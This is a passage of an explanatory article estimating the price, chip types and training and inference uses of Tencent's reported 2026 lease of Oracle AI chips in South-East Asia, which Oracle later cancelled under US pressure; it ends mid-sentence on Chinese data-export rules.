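# Why Tencent leased 100,000 Oracle AI chips outside China in 2026

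## The lease and what it buys

Tencent is a Chinese internet company that owns WeChat, the app people in China use for messages, payments and shopping. In 2026 it signed a five-year lease on about 100,000 AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. The chips were outside China, in several South-East Asian data centres of the American software company Oracle, and Tencent was to use them over a network. It was willing to pay about $2 billion in advance. The Financial Times first reported the lease on 1 October 2026 and put its value at about $7 billion. On 4 November the same newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease under pressure from the Trump administration.

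Tencent can afford the lease. Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), its results for the third quarter of 2026, reports 1.449 billion monthly accounts on WeChat and its mainland version, Weixin. Revenue for the quarter was 207.3 billion yuan, or about $31 billion. Roughly a third came from games and a fifth from advertising. Another 31% came from a segment that combines financial services, including payments, with Tencent's cloud business, which rents computing to other companies. Spread evenly, the Oracle lease would have cost $1.4 billion a year, a little over 1% of Tencent's revenue.

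Oracle made its name in database software and more recently began building data centres and renting them out. w.media's *OpenAI to rent 4.5 GW of data center power from Oracle* (2025) reports that this business took in $10.3 billion in 2025, and describes a contract worth about $30 billion a year with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Tencent was a mid-sized customer by comparison. Oracle had been expanding in Southeast Asia for some time. Lim's *Malaysia bags another cloud deal from U.S. Big Tech* (2024) reported a $6.5 billion pledge for Malaysia, and The Exchange Asia's *Oracle Advances Indonesia Cloud Strategy with DayOne Partnership* describes a plan to lease a site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Neither Oracle nor Tencent has said which sites the lease covered.

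### What the chips do

A neural network runs on a very large number of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does many of them at once. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known AI chips, but AMD in the United States and Huawei in China also make them. Computing power here means the amount of calculation a stock of chips can do in a given time. Engineers measure it in operations per second, and one petaFLOPS is a million billion operations per second.

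Training is the computation that produces a model, including the experiments before the final run and the tuning after it. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The amount of computation each requires depends on the number of tokens and the model's active parameters. A token is the unit of text, usually part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Parameters are the numerical weights a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token, which in many recent models is only some of them. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because it also requires working out how to adjust every weight. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations to write one token and 600 billion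 to learn from one.

### How good the evidence is

All public information about the terms comes from the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, relays that Tencent leased about 100,000 advanced chips for five years at about $7 billion, with some 30% paid upfront. Tencent could not get these chips in China. The lease was its largest overseas with a US cloud provider, and US export rules allowed it at the time. The news site RYT9, in a Thai summary of the story published on 1 October 2026, says there were two sources.

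Neither Oracle nor Tencent had confirmed the lease by 9 October, when *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) described its terms. *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), a Reuters dispatch published by Business Standard, reports the cancellation, but Reuters could not immediately verify it, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer its questions. Every calculation below depends on the $7 billion figure, which the dispatch calls an estimate. The figure comes from a newspaper's anonymous sources, and nobody has published a margin of error for it.

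The signing date is also vague. Dina says only "this year". RYT9 reports that the payment reduced Tencent's free cash flow (roughly, the cash that the business brings in minus what it invests) in the second quarter, so Tencent must have paid by the end of June. The lease was probably signed some months before the public heard of it.

The sources disagree slightly about whether there was a lease. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) describes a plan for "as many as" 100,000 chips, whereas the Reuters dispatch describes Oracle cancelling a contract. If the 30% upfront payment was real, a signed contract is more likely, because companies do not normally pay that much upfront on a proposal.

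Tencent came closest to confirming any of this on its quarterly results call on 18 November. According to the Chinese technology newsletter 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, the executive James Mitchell said recent changes were leading Tencent to exit some computing-power contracts it had already prepaid. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that he also said the outflow of prepayments might reverse in some quarters. Mitchell did not name Oracle. A new US rule on such leases was two days old by then, so the "changes" could have been the rule, the Oracle cancellation or both.

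### The price

A hundred thousand chips running 8,760 hours a year for five years provide 4.38 billion chip-hours. At $7 billion, that is about $1.60 per chip-hour, or $14,000 per chip per year.

That price looks cheap. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, put it at 43% below the standard rental rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, which implies a going rate of about $2.80. Tencent also rents chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, including the B200, through the Japanese company Datasection. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of 15,000 chips, and Benzinga also covers the three-year arrangement. If Tencent has all 15,000 chips, it is paying about $3.04 per chip-hour, and if it has fewer, it is paying more. Oracle's price was therefore at most a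 little over half of what Tencent pays for the Datasection chips.

Some of the gap may come from how the lease's hourly price was calculated. If "as many as 100,000" meant 80,000, the price would be $2.00. If Oracle had switched the chips on gradually over the first year, Tencent would have got a tenth fewer hours, at $1.78 each. Tencent also presumably pays for idle hours under the lease, whereas a customer who rents by the hour can stop. At $1.60 an hour against $2.80, Tencent would have had to keep the chips busy about 57% of the time to break even with hourly rental.

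If the $1.60 is right, though, the age of the chips does not easily explain it. Downing already compares the price with the H100 rate, so an H100 at $1.60 would still be 43% below that rate. For age alone to explain the gap, the chips would have to be older than the H100, something like Nvidia's A100 from 2020. It is hard to see why a company that wanted to train larger models would commit to chips that old until 2031.

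The upfront payment, 30% of $7 billion, comes to $2.1 billion. *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) says Oracle had recently priced a $20 billion funding round at interest of up to 8.65%. At that rate, and with the other $4.9 billion arriving evenly over the term, getting the money early is worth about $380 million to Oracle compared with five years of level payments. A lease without any prepayment would have had to cost about $1.70 per chip-hour to be worth the same. The prepayment therefore accounts for about ten cents of the $1.20 gap, and probably less, because 8.65% was the top of Oracle's range.

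Timing explains more of the gap. Downing compared the lease with rental rates in October, after prices had been climbing, but the two companies had apparently settled their price by June. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent's management said on the second-quarter results call that it could resell computing power it had prepaid for a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%. Nobody tied that remark to Oracle. If it did apply to the Oracle lease, the comparable price would rise from $1.70 to about $2.20, leaving a discount of roughly a fifth. A discount of that size would be unsurprising for a customer that takes 100,000 chips for five years and relieves Oracle of the risk that they sit idle.

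Oracle needed cash. Dina notes that its free cash flow had been negative for several quarters and that it was spending more on data centres than it earned. Stan adds that its shares had roughly halved in a year as investors grew wary of the borrowing. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and forecasts at least $30 billion of free cash flow the year after, according to EconoTimes, so money in 2026 was worth more to it than money later. Patrizio sees the $2.1 billion as a substantial source of funds for the build-out, and it is about a tenth of that $20 billion round.

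All this is a good reason for Oracle to ask for a deposit, but a weaker reason to cut the price, because rents were rising and Oracle could have expected to find other customers. A more ordinary motive for a discount is that Tencent would have filled several new sites at once and would have been a big customer other than OpenAI. The shares hardly changed on the day the lease became public.

### Which chips, and how much computing power

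Neither company has named the chip. The newspaper's description, advanced chips that are not available in China, fits an H100 and a B200 equally well. Patrizio points out that the chips may not be Nvidia's, since Oracle also rents out AMD chips. AMD (2025) said its chips first appeared on Oracle's cloud in 2024 and announced an initial batch of 50,000 of its newer MI450 for the third quarter of 2026. That batch is half the size of Tencent's lease and came after the lease was apparently signed, so the MI450 is unlikely to have supplied all of it.

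Tencent was getting much more computing power if the chips were B200s than if they were H100s. Oracle's own publicity can be used, with some care, to estimate the newer chip's speed. *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* (Zeichick, 2025) describes a cluster of up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs with a speed of 16 zettaFLOPS, or 16 million petaFLOPS, which comes to 20 petaFLOPS per chip. The H100 is usually rated at about 1 petaFLOPS, but the newer chip is not twenty times as fast, because the two ratings are for calculations with numbers of different lengths. Briefly's *Oracle aims to bring another 18 zettaFLOPS online in 2H 2026* explains that Oracle's figure is for "sparse FP4", meaning calculations with four-bit numbers in which the chip may skip some of the zeros. Without the skipping, the speed falls to 10 petaFLOPS. Using eight-bit numbers halves it to 5, and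 using 16-bit numbers, as in the H100's rating, halves it again to 2.5.

| | If H100-class | If B200-class |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit | about 1 petaFLOPS | about 2.5 petaFLOPS |
| Peak speed of 100,000 chips | 100,000 petaFLOPS | 250,000 petaFLOPS |
| Oracle lease, per petaFLOPS for one hour | $1.60 | $0.64 |
| Comparable rental, per chip-hour | $2.80 (Downing) | at least $3.04 (Benzinga) |
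| Comparable rental, per petaFLOPS for one hour | $2.80 | at least $1.22 |

The factor of 2.5 is a fair guide for training. The newer chip's advantage can be larger for inference, because many companies now run their finished models in four-bit arithmetic, which the H100 has no circuits for.

By this measure, the lease may not have been a bargain. If the chips were H100s, Tencent was paying Oracle $1.60 for an amount of computation that could cost it as little as $1.22 at Datasection. Datasection would be the more expensive of the two if Tencent has fewer than about 11,400 of its 15,000 chips, which is quite possible. If the Oracle chips were B200s, Tencent was getting its computing power for about half the Datasection price, or less. The public evidence does not settle which chips Tencent leased. Oracle had no evident need to lease out new chips that cheaply, which suggests they were H100s,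 but the five-year term suggests B200s, since an H100 would be a very old chip by 2031.

Even the lower figure is a great deal of computing power. For a hypothetical but plausible model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, the final run would take 3 × 10^25 operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in practice. At 40% of peak, the run would need about 21 million chip-hours on H100s, or $33 million at Oracle's price. On B200s it would need about 8 million chip-hours, or $13 million. The H100 run would use half of one per cent of the hours that 100,000 chips provide over the five-year lease, so most of the hours would have had to go to experiments, many other models, or work other than training.

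## Training larger Hunyuan models

According to Dina, Tencent's executives put training larger Hunyuan models first among the uses of new computing power and running them second, and renting the computing power to Tencent Cloud customers may come later. It is not clear whether the executives meant the Oracle chips in particular.

Remarks on the November results call support this. According to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the latest restrictions on advanced chips would affect training and might delay the next model. Mitchell added that Tencent's office assistant and the models Tencent hosts for cloud customers could run on Chinese chips. If both are right, the chips that Tencent can get only abroad matter most for training. Tencent probably did not put training strictly first, though, because it attributes its faster cloud growth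 in the third quarter partly to giving cloud customers more computing power.

### From Hy3 to Hy4

Hunyuan, or Hy for short, is Tencent's family of language models. InfoWorld's *Former OpenAI research scientist launches new AI model for Tencent* calls the Hy3 preview Tencent's first major AI update since the company hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. Yao is now Tencent's chief AI scientist and runs the Hunyuan team. In February 2026 Tencent rebuilt its systems for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and for reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Tencent also set up a foundation model department. 字母榜's *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了* (2026) counts Hy4 preview as the first new model since then.

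Tencent's Hunyuan models grew quickly. Hy3, released in July, had 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active (Willison, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, 2026). Hy4 preview, released on 28 August, had 770 billion, 49 billion of them active (Tencent, 2026). Only some of its parameters are active because it uses a design called a mixture of experts. In nearly every layer, each token passes through eight of 256 small sub-networks, plus one that all tokens share. Tencent's model documentation, *Hy4 preview*, attributes the improvement over Hy3 to a larger model, more training data, longer inputs and a much larger post-training run (post-training is everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning).

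Tencent released the finished Hy4 on 4 November. Dotson's *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (2026) reports that Tencent substantially increased both pre-training and post-training, and that Hy4 can understand images and operate a computer. Hy4 flash, a cheaper model for everyday work, followed on 16 November. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布Hy4 flash* (2026) reports that it has 224 billion parameters, including 64 billion in a lookup table, and that only 12 billion are active.

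A large model that is expensive to run can still be useful for training smaller ones. Tencent trained Hy4 flash partly on the output of Hy4, a technique called distillation, and then used reinforcement learning to make the smaller model's output about half as long. In Tencent's internal tests, Hy4 flash did slightly better than Hy4 preview, which has four times as many active parameters. A larger successor to Hy4 could be used to train a better small model.

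The timing is consistent with Tencent wanting the Oracle chips for this programme. Tencent had apparently signed the lease by the end of June, before it released the final Hy3. By 12 August, it was promising a larger Hy4 soon, according to TechWeb's *腾讯Q2财报* (2026). Tencent does not appear to have said where it trained any of these models, so it is unclear whether it used Oracle's chips for any of them.

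### How the models compare

Hy4 is among the best Chinese models. Tencent told reporters that Hy4 ranked second among Chinese models on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Hy4 was the top open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on Agent Arena, which ranks models on practical tasks, and Tencent says it led all Chinese models there as of 6 November.

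On Tencent's own evidence for the preview, its lead over other Chinese developers is small. In a blind comparison, 163 Tencent experts rated the models' answers to 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, against 2.92 for Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and 2.94 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The published percentages correspond to 95 wins, 82 losses and 26 ties against GLM 5.3, and 104 wins, 83 losses and 16 ties against Kimi K3. If the models were equally good, a gap between wins and losses at least as large as the one against GLM 5.3 would occur more than a third of the time, and one at least as large as that against Kimi K3 about one time in seven. The results are decent evidence that Hy4 preview was in the same class as its rivals, but not that it was better.

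There is less evidence of how Hunyuan compares with American rivals. According to 字母榜, Hy4 preview scored 85.4 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, which put it third in the world. In another blind test, 85 Tencent employees rated Hy4 flash at 2.79 out of 4 across 259 office tasks, against 2.81 for Claude Haiku 5.5. That is effectively a tie, but Haiku is the American company Anthropic's small model, so the result is little evidence of how Hunyuan compares with the large ones. The Hunyuan team seems to think it is behind. *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that, when asked whether it could catch up with the most advanced models despite the chip restrictions, the team answered that it was squeezing the most out of its existing resources to reach the frontier.

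So Tencent has a good reason to train something bigger. Whether that takes 100,000 chips for five years is a matter of arithmetic.

### What one training run costs

Two of the six operations in the rule of thumb from the previous section are the multiplication and addition that inference also needs. The other four come from working backwards through the network from the error in the model's prediction. For each weight this takes one multiplication and addition to find out how the weight contributed to the error, and another pair to pass the error back to the layer before. As a formula:

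training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tencent has not published how many tokens it trained Hy4 preview on. If it used 30 trillion, which is plausible for a large model of its generation, the run would take 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion, or about 9 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and would finish in about 61 hours.

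| Model | Released in 2026 | Active parameters | Operations for 30 trillion tokens | Time on 100,000 H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | July | 21 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 days |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 49 billion | 8.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 days |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November | 12 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 0.6 days |

The 40% is a little optimistic, judging by the figures the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its V3 model in 2024. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. By the rule of six, each chip averaged about 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak, with much of the work done in faster eight-bit arithmetic. At 35%, the Hy4 preview run would still take just under three days.

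At Oracle's price of $1.60 per chip-hour, that run costs about $10 million and uses roughly a seven-hundredth of the hours in the lease. The token count could be wrong by a factor of two, and the rule omits some of the extra work that very long inputs require. But even if the run took ten times as many chip-hours, it would occupy the leased chips for less than one month of the 60-month term, so one final run of this size can't explain the lease.

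### Larger successors

Tencent's next Hunyuan model will need more computing power. In a public Q&A on Reddit on 21 November, Tencent's researchers said it would be significantly larger, but they would not confirm one questioner's guess of 1.5 to 2 trillion parameters. Another questioner said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Moonshot were moving towards 3 or even 5 trillion. Yicai Global reports that both companies are approaching one trillion, so the larger figures may be rumour.

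If the next Hy model has 2 trillion parameters and the same share of them are active as in Hy4 preview, it would have about 127 billion active parameters. Training it on 60 trillion tokens would take 4.6 × 10^25 operations for the final run, or 13 days on all 100,000 chips. With 5 trillion parameters, the final run would take 33 days, still under 2% of the lease.

It is also unclear how much Tencent wants very large models. Asked about rivals, its researchers said that a well-made smaller model can beat a larger one and costs less, and that developers learn more from building it. Hy4 flash's results lend this some support. But the researchers were speaking about two weeks after the reported loss of the Oracle chips and five days after the US restricted such leases, when Tencent had good reason to present a shortage as a choice. In the same session they said they believed in scaling laws,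 the observed regularities in how models improve as developers add parameters, data and computation, and would keep investing in scaling.

In a talk at Tsinghua University on 18 November, Tencent scientist Yao recalled trying to train a 13-billion-parameter model on examples of ReAct, Yao's own method for getting a model to alternate between reasoning and action. It worked badly, and Yao began to doubt the idea, but later concluded that the model had probably been too small. A lab that has only enough chips for small models risks abandoning good ideas that would work in larger ones.

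Yao also cautioned, in reply to a question about robotics start-ups, that extra chips are useless without enough data and training methods that can use them. High-quality computer code, for example, is expensive to obtain, and a model trained on the same code too many times may just memorise it. So some of a tenfold increase in chips would have to go into other kinds of training, rather than all of it into a larger pre-training run.

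### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, and Yicai Global reports that the Hunyuan team is investing heavily in it. In GRPO, one method that Yao discussed at Tsinghua, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. A checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats over many problems.

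Each attempt takes about two operations per active parameter per token to write, and six more to learn from. An office or programming task can also leave chips idle while the model waits for results from tools, and chips sit idle when some attempts finish long before others. Writing text one token at a time is also slow because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating.

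As an example with invented but reasonable numbers, a million tasks with 64 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt would come to 3.2 trillion tokens. At eight operations per active parameter per token, Hy4 preview would need 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about a seventh as many as its pre-training. But if the chips averaged 5% of their peak speed because of the waiting, the job would occupy all 100,000 of them for 2.9 days, slightly longer than the pre-training run. Tencent is also lengthening the texts it uses for this training so that its models can keep track of longer tasks, which will increase the computing required.

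### Experiments and failed runs

Most of a developer's training computation may not go into the models it releases. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing power for R&D in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest probably went to experiments, other research and unreleased models. DeepSeek also cautioned that the reported cost of V3, about $5.6 million, excluded earlier research and experiments. Tencent has published no such breakdown, and its spending in 2026 may differ from OpenAI's in 2024, but it also has to find out what works before it commits to a large run.

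Tencent's researchers have described two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, they remove or change one ingredient, such as a source of data, and train again to see what difference it makes. In a scaling ladder, they test the same design at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows or disappears. Tencent used ladders to decide how many parameters should be active and to choose the architecture of Hy4 flash.

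The smallest test models in a scaling ladder need little computation. A model with a tenth of the active parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, uses a hundredth of the computation of the final run. A model with half the parameters and half the tokens uses a quarter, so four such tests take as much computation as the final run. A lab short of chips will therefore skip the larger tests, which best predict how a large model will behave.

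This seems to have happened with Hy4. One of Tencent's researchers said that the step up from Hy3 had been very hard, and that the team began training with a lot of uncertainty and without having done many detailed ablations. Training went surprisingly well, and the researcher compared it to going all in on a bet and winning. This account is the most direct evidence that more chips would have changed how Tencent trains its models. With more chips, Tencent would presumably have run more tests first, and a failed run would have used up a smaller share of its supply.

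Several teams also need chips at the same time. In the Reddit session, Tencent's researchers said that a smaller Hy4-mini and an even cheaper "Flash-Lite" were on the way, and that they were considering a model with 24 to 31 billion parameters, all of them active, and a smaller image model. Software is also starting to add to the demand. Dotson reports that Tencent used Hyra 2.0, a system in which Hy4 acts as a research assistant, to improve how it pre-trains smaller models. Tencent's researchers consider this kind of self-improvement to be at an early stage. If it matures, the number of experiments will depend more on how many chips Tencent has than on how many researchers it employs.

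Training could plausibly use most of the lease, but only if Tencent planned much larger models than Hy4 and a lot of experiments. Otherwise it would have had plenty of chips left over for other work. For a rough estimate, suppose Tencent trains three large models a year, with the reinforcement learning described above for each, and spends four hours on experiments for every hour of final training. Models the size of Hy4 preview would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 80 days a year, while models with 2 trillion parameters would occupy them for about 310 days. These figures depend heavily on the four-to-one ratio, which is a guess. At one to one, the larger models would need only about 125 days. If the chips were B200s, all of these times would shrink by more than half.

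### Why training can happen far away

Training is convenient to move abroad because the chips need to be close to each other but not to developers or users. In a large run, each chip handles part of the model or data, and every few seconds the chips must combine their corrections to the weights. Willison lists Hy4 preview as a 1.56-terabyte download. Sending that much data over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 21 minutes, far too long to wait after each training step. Developers therefore put the chips in one building or a few neighbouring ones, connected by much faster links.

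The traffic in and out of the building is modest by comparison. Thirty trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, take up about 120 terabytes. Tencent would have to send them only once, which would take a little over a day on the same 10-gigabit connection. Copying the finished model back to China would take the 21 minutes mentioned earlier.

The Oracle chips were in several data centres, however, so Tencent probably could not have used all 100,000 for a single run. If the chips were split equally among five sites, a run the size of Hy4 preview would take 13 days at one site instead of two and a half days across all five. The split hardly matters for separate experiments. It is also manageable in reinforcement learning, because one site can update the model while others generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy.

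Distance would not have stopped Tencent from using the chips to answer users, either. Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal in a straight optical fibre would make the round trip in about 26 milliseconds. Users would not notice that delay in an assistant that takes several seconds to reply.

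## Running AI products for Tencent's users

Tencent's largest known use of inference is WorkBuddy, an office agent it released in China in March 2026. An agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to work through a task in many steps. TechNode's *Tencent launches WorkBuddy productivity AI agent for global users* (2026) explains that WorkBuddy takes a request in ordinary language, breaks it into smaller tasks, calls outside tools such as Gmail and Google Drive, and produces finished work. Users can also give it jobs remotely from WeChat or Slack.

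By early November more than 10 million people a day were using WorkBuddy, consuming more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Tencent's third-quarter results. Tencent says WorkBuddy uses more language-model tokens than any other AI product in China. 虎嗅网's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026) reports that ByteDance announced 8 million daily users for its rival office agent three minutes before Tencent's results call began.

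### Why an office agent uses so many tokens

A hundred trillion tokens a day among 10 million users is 10 million tokens each, about as much text as 75 novels. Almost all of it is text the model reads repeatedly, because a language model keeps no memory between calls and the agent has to send it the whole history of the task at every step.

Suppose a task takes 40 steps and starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, typically a command to a tool, and the tool returns 1,500 tokens of results. Because the model rereads all the earlier text at each step, it reads 88,000 tokens at the last step and 1.96 million over the whole task, but writes only 20,000. Five such tasks use about 10 million tokens, so Tencent's figure is plausible for someone who uses WorkBuddy through the working day. The average presumably combines many light users with some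 very heavy ones. Lau said on the call that some users spend as much as 40,000 yuan (about $6,000) a month on tokens.

Tencent's own chips may not process all of this. WorkBuddy offers many models from other developers, and Lau called it the largest customer of nearly all of China's open-weight models. 卫夕指北 points out that Tencent has not said how much of that work it hosts itself and how much it buys from the developers. Users can also connect a model they pay for elsewhere. The figure also dates from a free promotion that ended on 15 November, so usage may have fallen since.

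### Tencent's other AI products

Tencent offers CodeBuddy, its agent for programmers, as a plug-in for existing programming software, a standalone program and a command-line tool. It probably uses tokens much as WorkBuddy does, since a coding agent also has to reread files and test results as it works. Tencent's results don't include a usage figure for CodeBuddy.

Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, could gain many more users. Tencent began a small test in June and has since widened it. Xiaowei had 30 million daily users in November, the first figure Tencent had released, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). That is about 2% of the 1.449 billion monthly accounts on WeChat and Weixin.

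For now, Xiaowei takes little computing power to run. It uses WeLM, a fairly small model from WeChat's own team, and Lau said Tencent had deliberately made it less capable than Meta's rival, Muse. If each user consumes 20,000 tokens a day, which is a guess, Xiaowei's 30 million users need 0.6 trillion a day, less than 1% of WorkBuddy's total. Even 500 million users would need only 10 trillion. But Lau expects Xiaowei to be as strong as Muse within a year to 18 months. If it then carried out long tasks and used a million tokens per person per day, 500 million users would consume 500 trillion, five times WorkBuddy's total in November.

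Lau said that opening Xiaowei to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would still cost less per quarter than Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, did early in the year. Yuanbao's costs may have been unusually high then, because Tencent promoted it heavily over the Spring Festival. Users took part in 3.6 billion prize draws and completed more than a billion AI tasks during the festival, according to Dataconomy.

Yuanbao did not do as well as Tencent had hoped. TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) reports that Tencent has substantially cut spending on the app and now wants to improve what it can do instead of adding users. It is unclear how many chips this freed. 卫夕指北 notes that growth in Tencent's marketing costs fell from 44% in the first quarter to 6% in the third. Much of the saving may therefore have been in advertising and giveaways.

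Tencent also uses AI models to choose advertisements and recommend videos. These models are generally far smaller than a chatbot's, but they score many candidates each time someone scrolls. Tencent's gross margin on advertising fell from 57% to 52% in a year, which it attributes to the running costs of AI and to content for its new short-drama service. On quarterly advertising revenue of 43 billion yuan, that is a loss of about 1.8 billion yuan, or $270 million. If half of that went to computing power, it would rent nearly 40,000 chips for the quarter at Oracle's price of $1.60 per chip-hour. Tencent does not publish the split between AI and content costs, so this estimate only suggests that advertising may also use many chips.

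### How many chips WorkBuddy needs

The rule of two operations per active parameter per token gives a starting point:

chips needed ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of the peak it reaches)

A hundred trillion tokens a day is 1.16 billion per second. Processing all of them with Hy4 flash, which has 12 billion active parameters, would take 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that peak, the work would take about 94,000 H100s, close to the 100,000 chips Tencent leased from Oracle. Hy4, which has 49 billion active parameters, would need about 380,000.

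The match with the lease is a coincidence. Tencent counted the 100 trillion tokens before it released Hy4 flash, and both estimates are probably well above the actual number.

The main reason is that a model does not have to reprocess text it has just read. Processing each token produces intermediate results that later tokens need, and the operator can store these in a cache. In the 40-step task above, fewer than 90,000 of the 1.98 million tokens are new, so the cache could in principle save 95% of the work. But operators have limited memory and delete old entries, so the model may have to process the whole history again when a user returns after a break. Tencent has not said whether its 100 trillion tokens include cached ones. Usage counts in the industry normally do, and 10 million tokens per user would be hard to explain otherwise.

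Operators can also double an H100's speed by running the finished model with eight-bit numbers, usually at little cost in quality.

Three other factors raise the number of chips Tencent needs. Chips are much less efficient at writing text than at reading it. Office workers also tend to use AI at the same hours. If nearly all the work falls within ten hours of the day, Tencent needs about two and a half times as many chips as it would if the work were spread evenly over the day, though it could use the idle ones for training at night. Long inputs add work that the rule of two leaves out, because the model has to compare each new token with earlier ones.

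The table applies these corrections one after another. It assumes that 80% of the tokens come from the cache, 19% are new input and 1% are output, and that the chips write output at 5% of their peak speed. All four figures are guesses.

| H100-class chips needed for 100 trillion tokens a day | 12 billion active parameters | 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, at 30% of peak speed | 94,000 | 380,000 |
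| With cached input and slower writing | 23,000 | 96,000 |
| With eight-bit numbers as well | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| With enough chips for office hours | 29,000 | 120,000 |
| With half as much work again for long inputs | 44,000 | 180,000 |

Together, the corrections cut the simple estimate by about half. The result is most sensitive to the share of tokens that come from the cache. If that share were only half, the figure in the last row would roughly double.

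Tencent's accounts allow a rough check. Its gross profit in the third quarter was 115.9 billion yuan, and 卫夕指北 reports that it would have been 118 billion without the new AI products (the Hy models, Yuanbao, CodeBuddy, WorkBuddy and Xiaowei). So these products cost about $300 million more to run than they brought in. WorkBuddy's revenue had reached an annual rate of $500 million by mid-November, so it earned less than $125 million in the third quarter. If the others earned little, all of them together cost at most about $425 million to run. At Oracle's price, that would lease 120,000 chips for the quarter.

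The check is not conclusive, because usage was still growing and Tencent may record the cost of computing for free users under marketing or research. But 380,000 chips for WorkBuddy alone still looks far too high. Mitchell also said on the call that inference now needs surprisingly few chips.

### What smaller models save

Hy4 flash is priced at a twentieth of Hy4, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线* (2026). IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that in Tencent's internal office test, completing a task with Hy4 flash cost a twentieth as much as with Hy4 and a thirteenth as much as with Hy4 preview.

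The saving in computing power is probably smaller. Hy4 flash has a quarter of Hy4 preview's active parameters and its answers are half as long, so it should need about an eighth of the computation to write an answer. Cheaper handling of long inputs or a lower profit margin could explain the rest of the gap. Hy4 and Hy4 preview are the same size, but the two ratios imply that Hy4 costs about 50% more per task. Hy4 must either use more tokens or have a higher price per token, so active parameters alone are a poor guide to cost.

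Lower prices also attract more use. Customers used 50 trillion Hy4 flash tokens on its first day, and first-day use inside WorkBuddy was ten times that of Hy4 preview. With a quarter of the operations per token, ten times the tokens requires about two and a half times as much computation. Some of this use must have replaced use of other models, and WorkBuddy itself had grown since August, so the low price created less extra demand than that. But there is no sign yet that cheap models have reduced Tencent's need for chips.

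Tencent does not want everyone to stay on the small model. Lau described Hy4 flash as a way to win customers and the stronger models as the way to earn money from them. Demand for the stronger models seems real. *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用 腾讯市值却创今年新低* (乐天, 2026) reports that many WorkBuddy users hit their usage limits on the day Hy4 came out, and that Tencent then expanded capacity tenfold. The Oracle cancellation became public at about the same time, so Tencent evidently had other chips to use, although the increase may have been small in absolute terms because the model was only one day old.

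### What could run in South-East Asia

The delay to Singapore is too short to notice in an assistant. It matters a little more for advertising and recommendation systems, which must finish their calculations before a page loads. Those systems also depend on a constant stream of data about what users are doing. For both reasons, Tencent has good reason to keep them in China.

Chinese law is a bigger obstacle. Under rules the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, a company must generally pass a government security assessment before sending the personal information of more than a million people abroad in a calendar year. For sensitive information, such as medical records or bank details, the limit is 10,000 people. Sending a request to a data centre in Malaysia counts as an export even if the operator deletes it a second later. WorkBuddy has 10 million daily users, and the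 files they give it contain other people's names and details.

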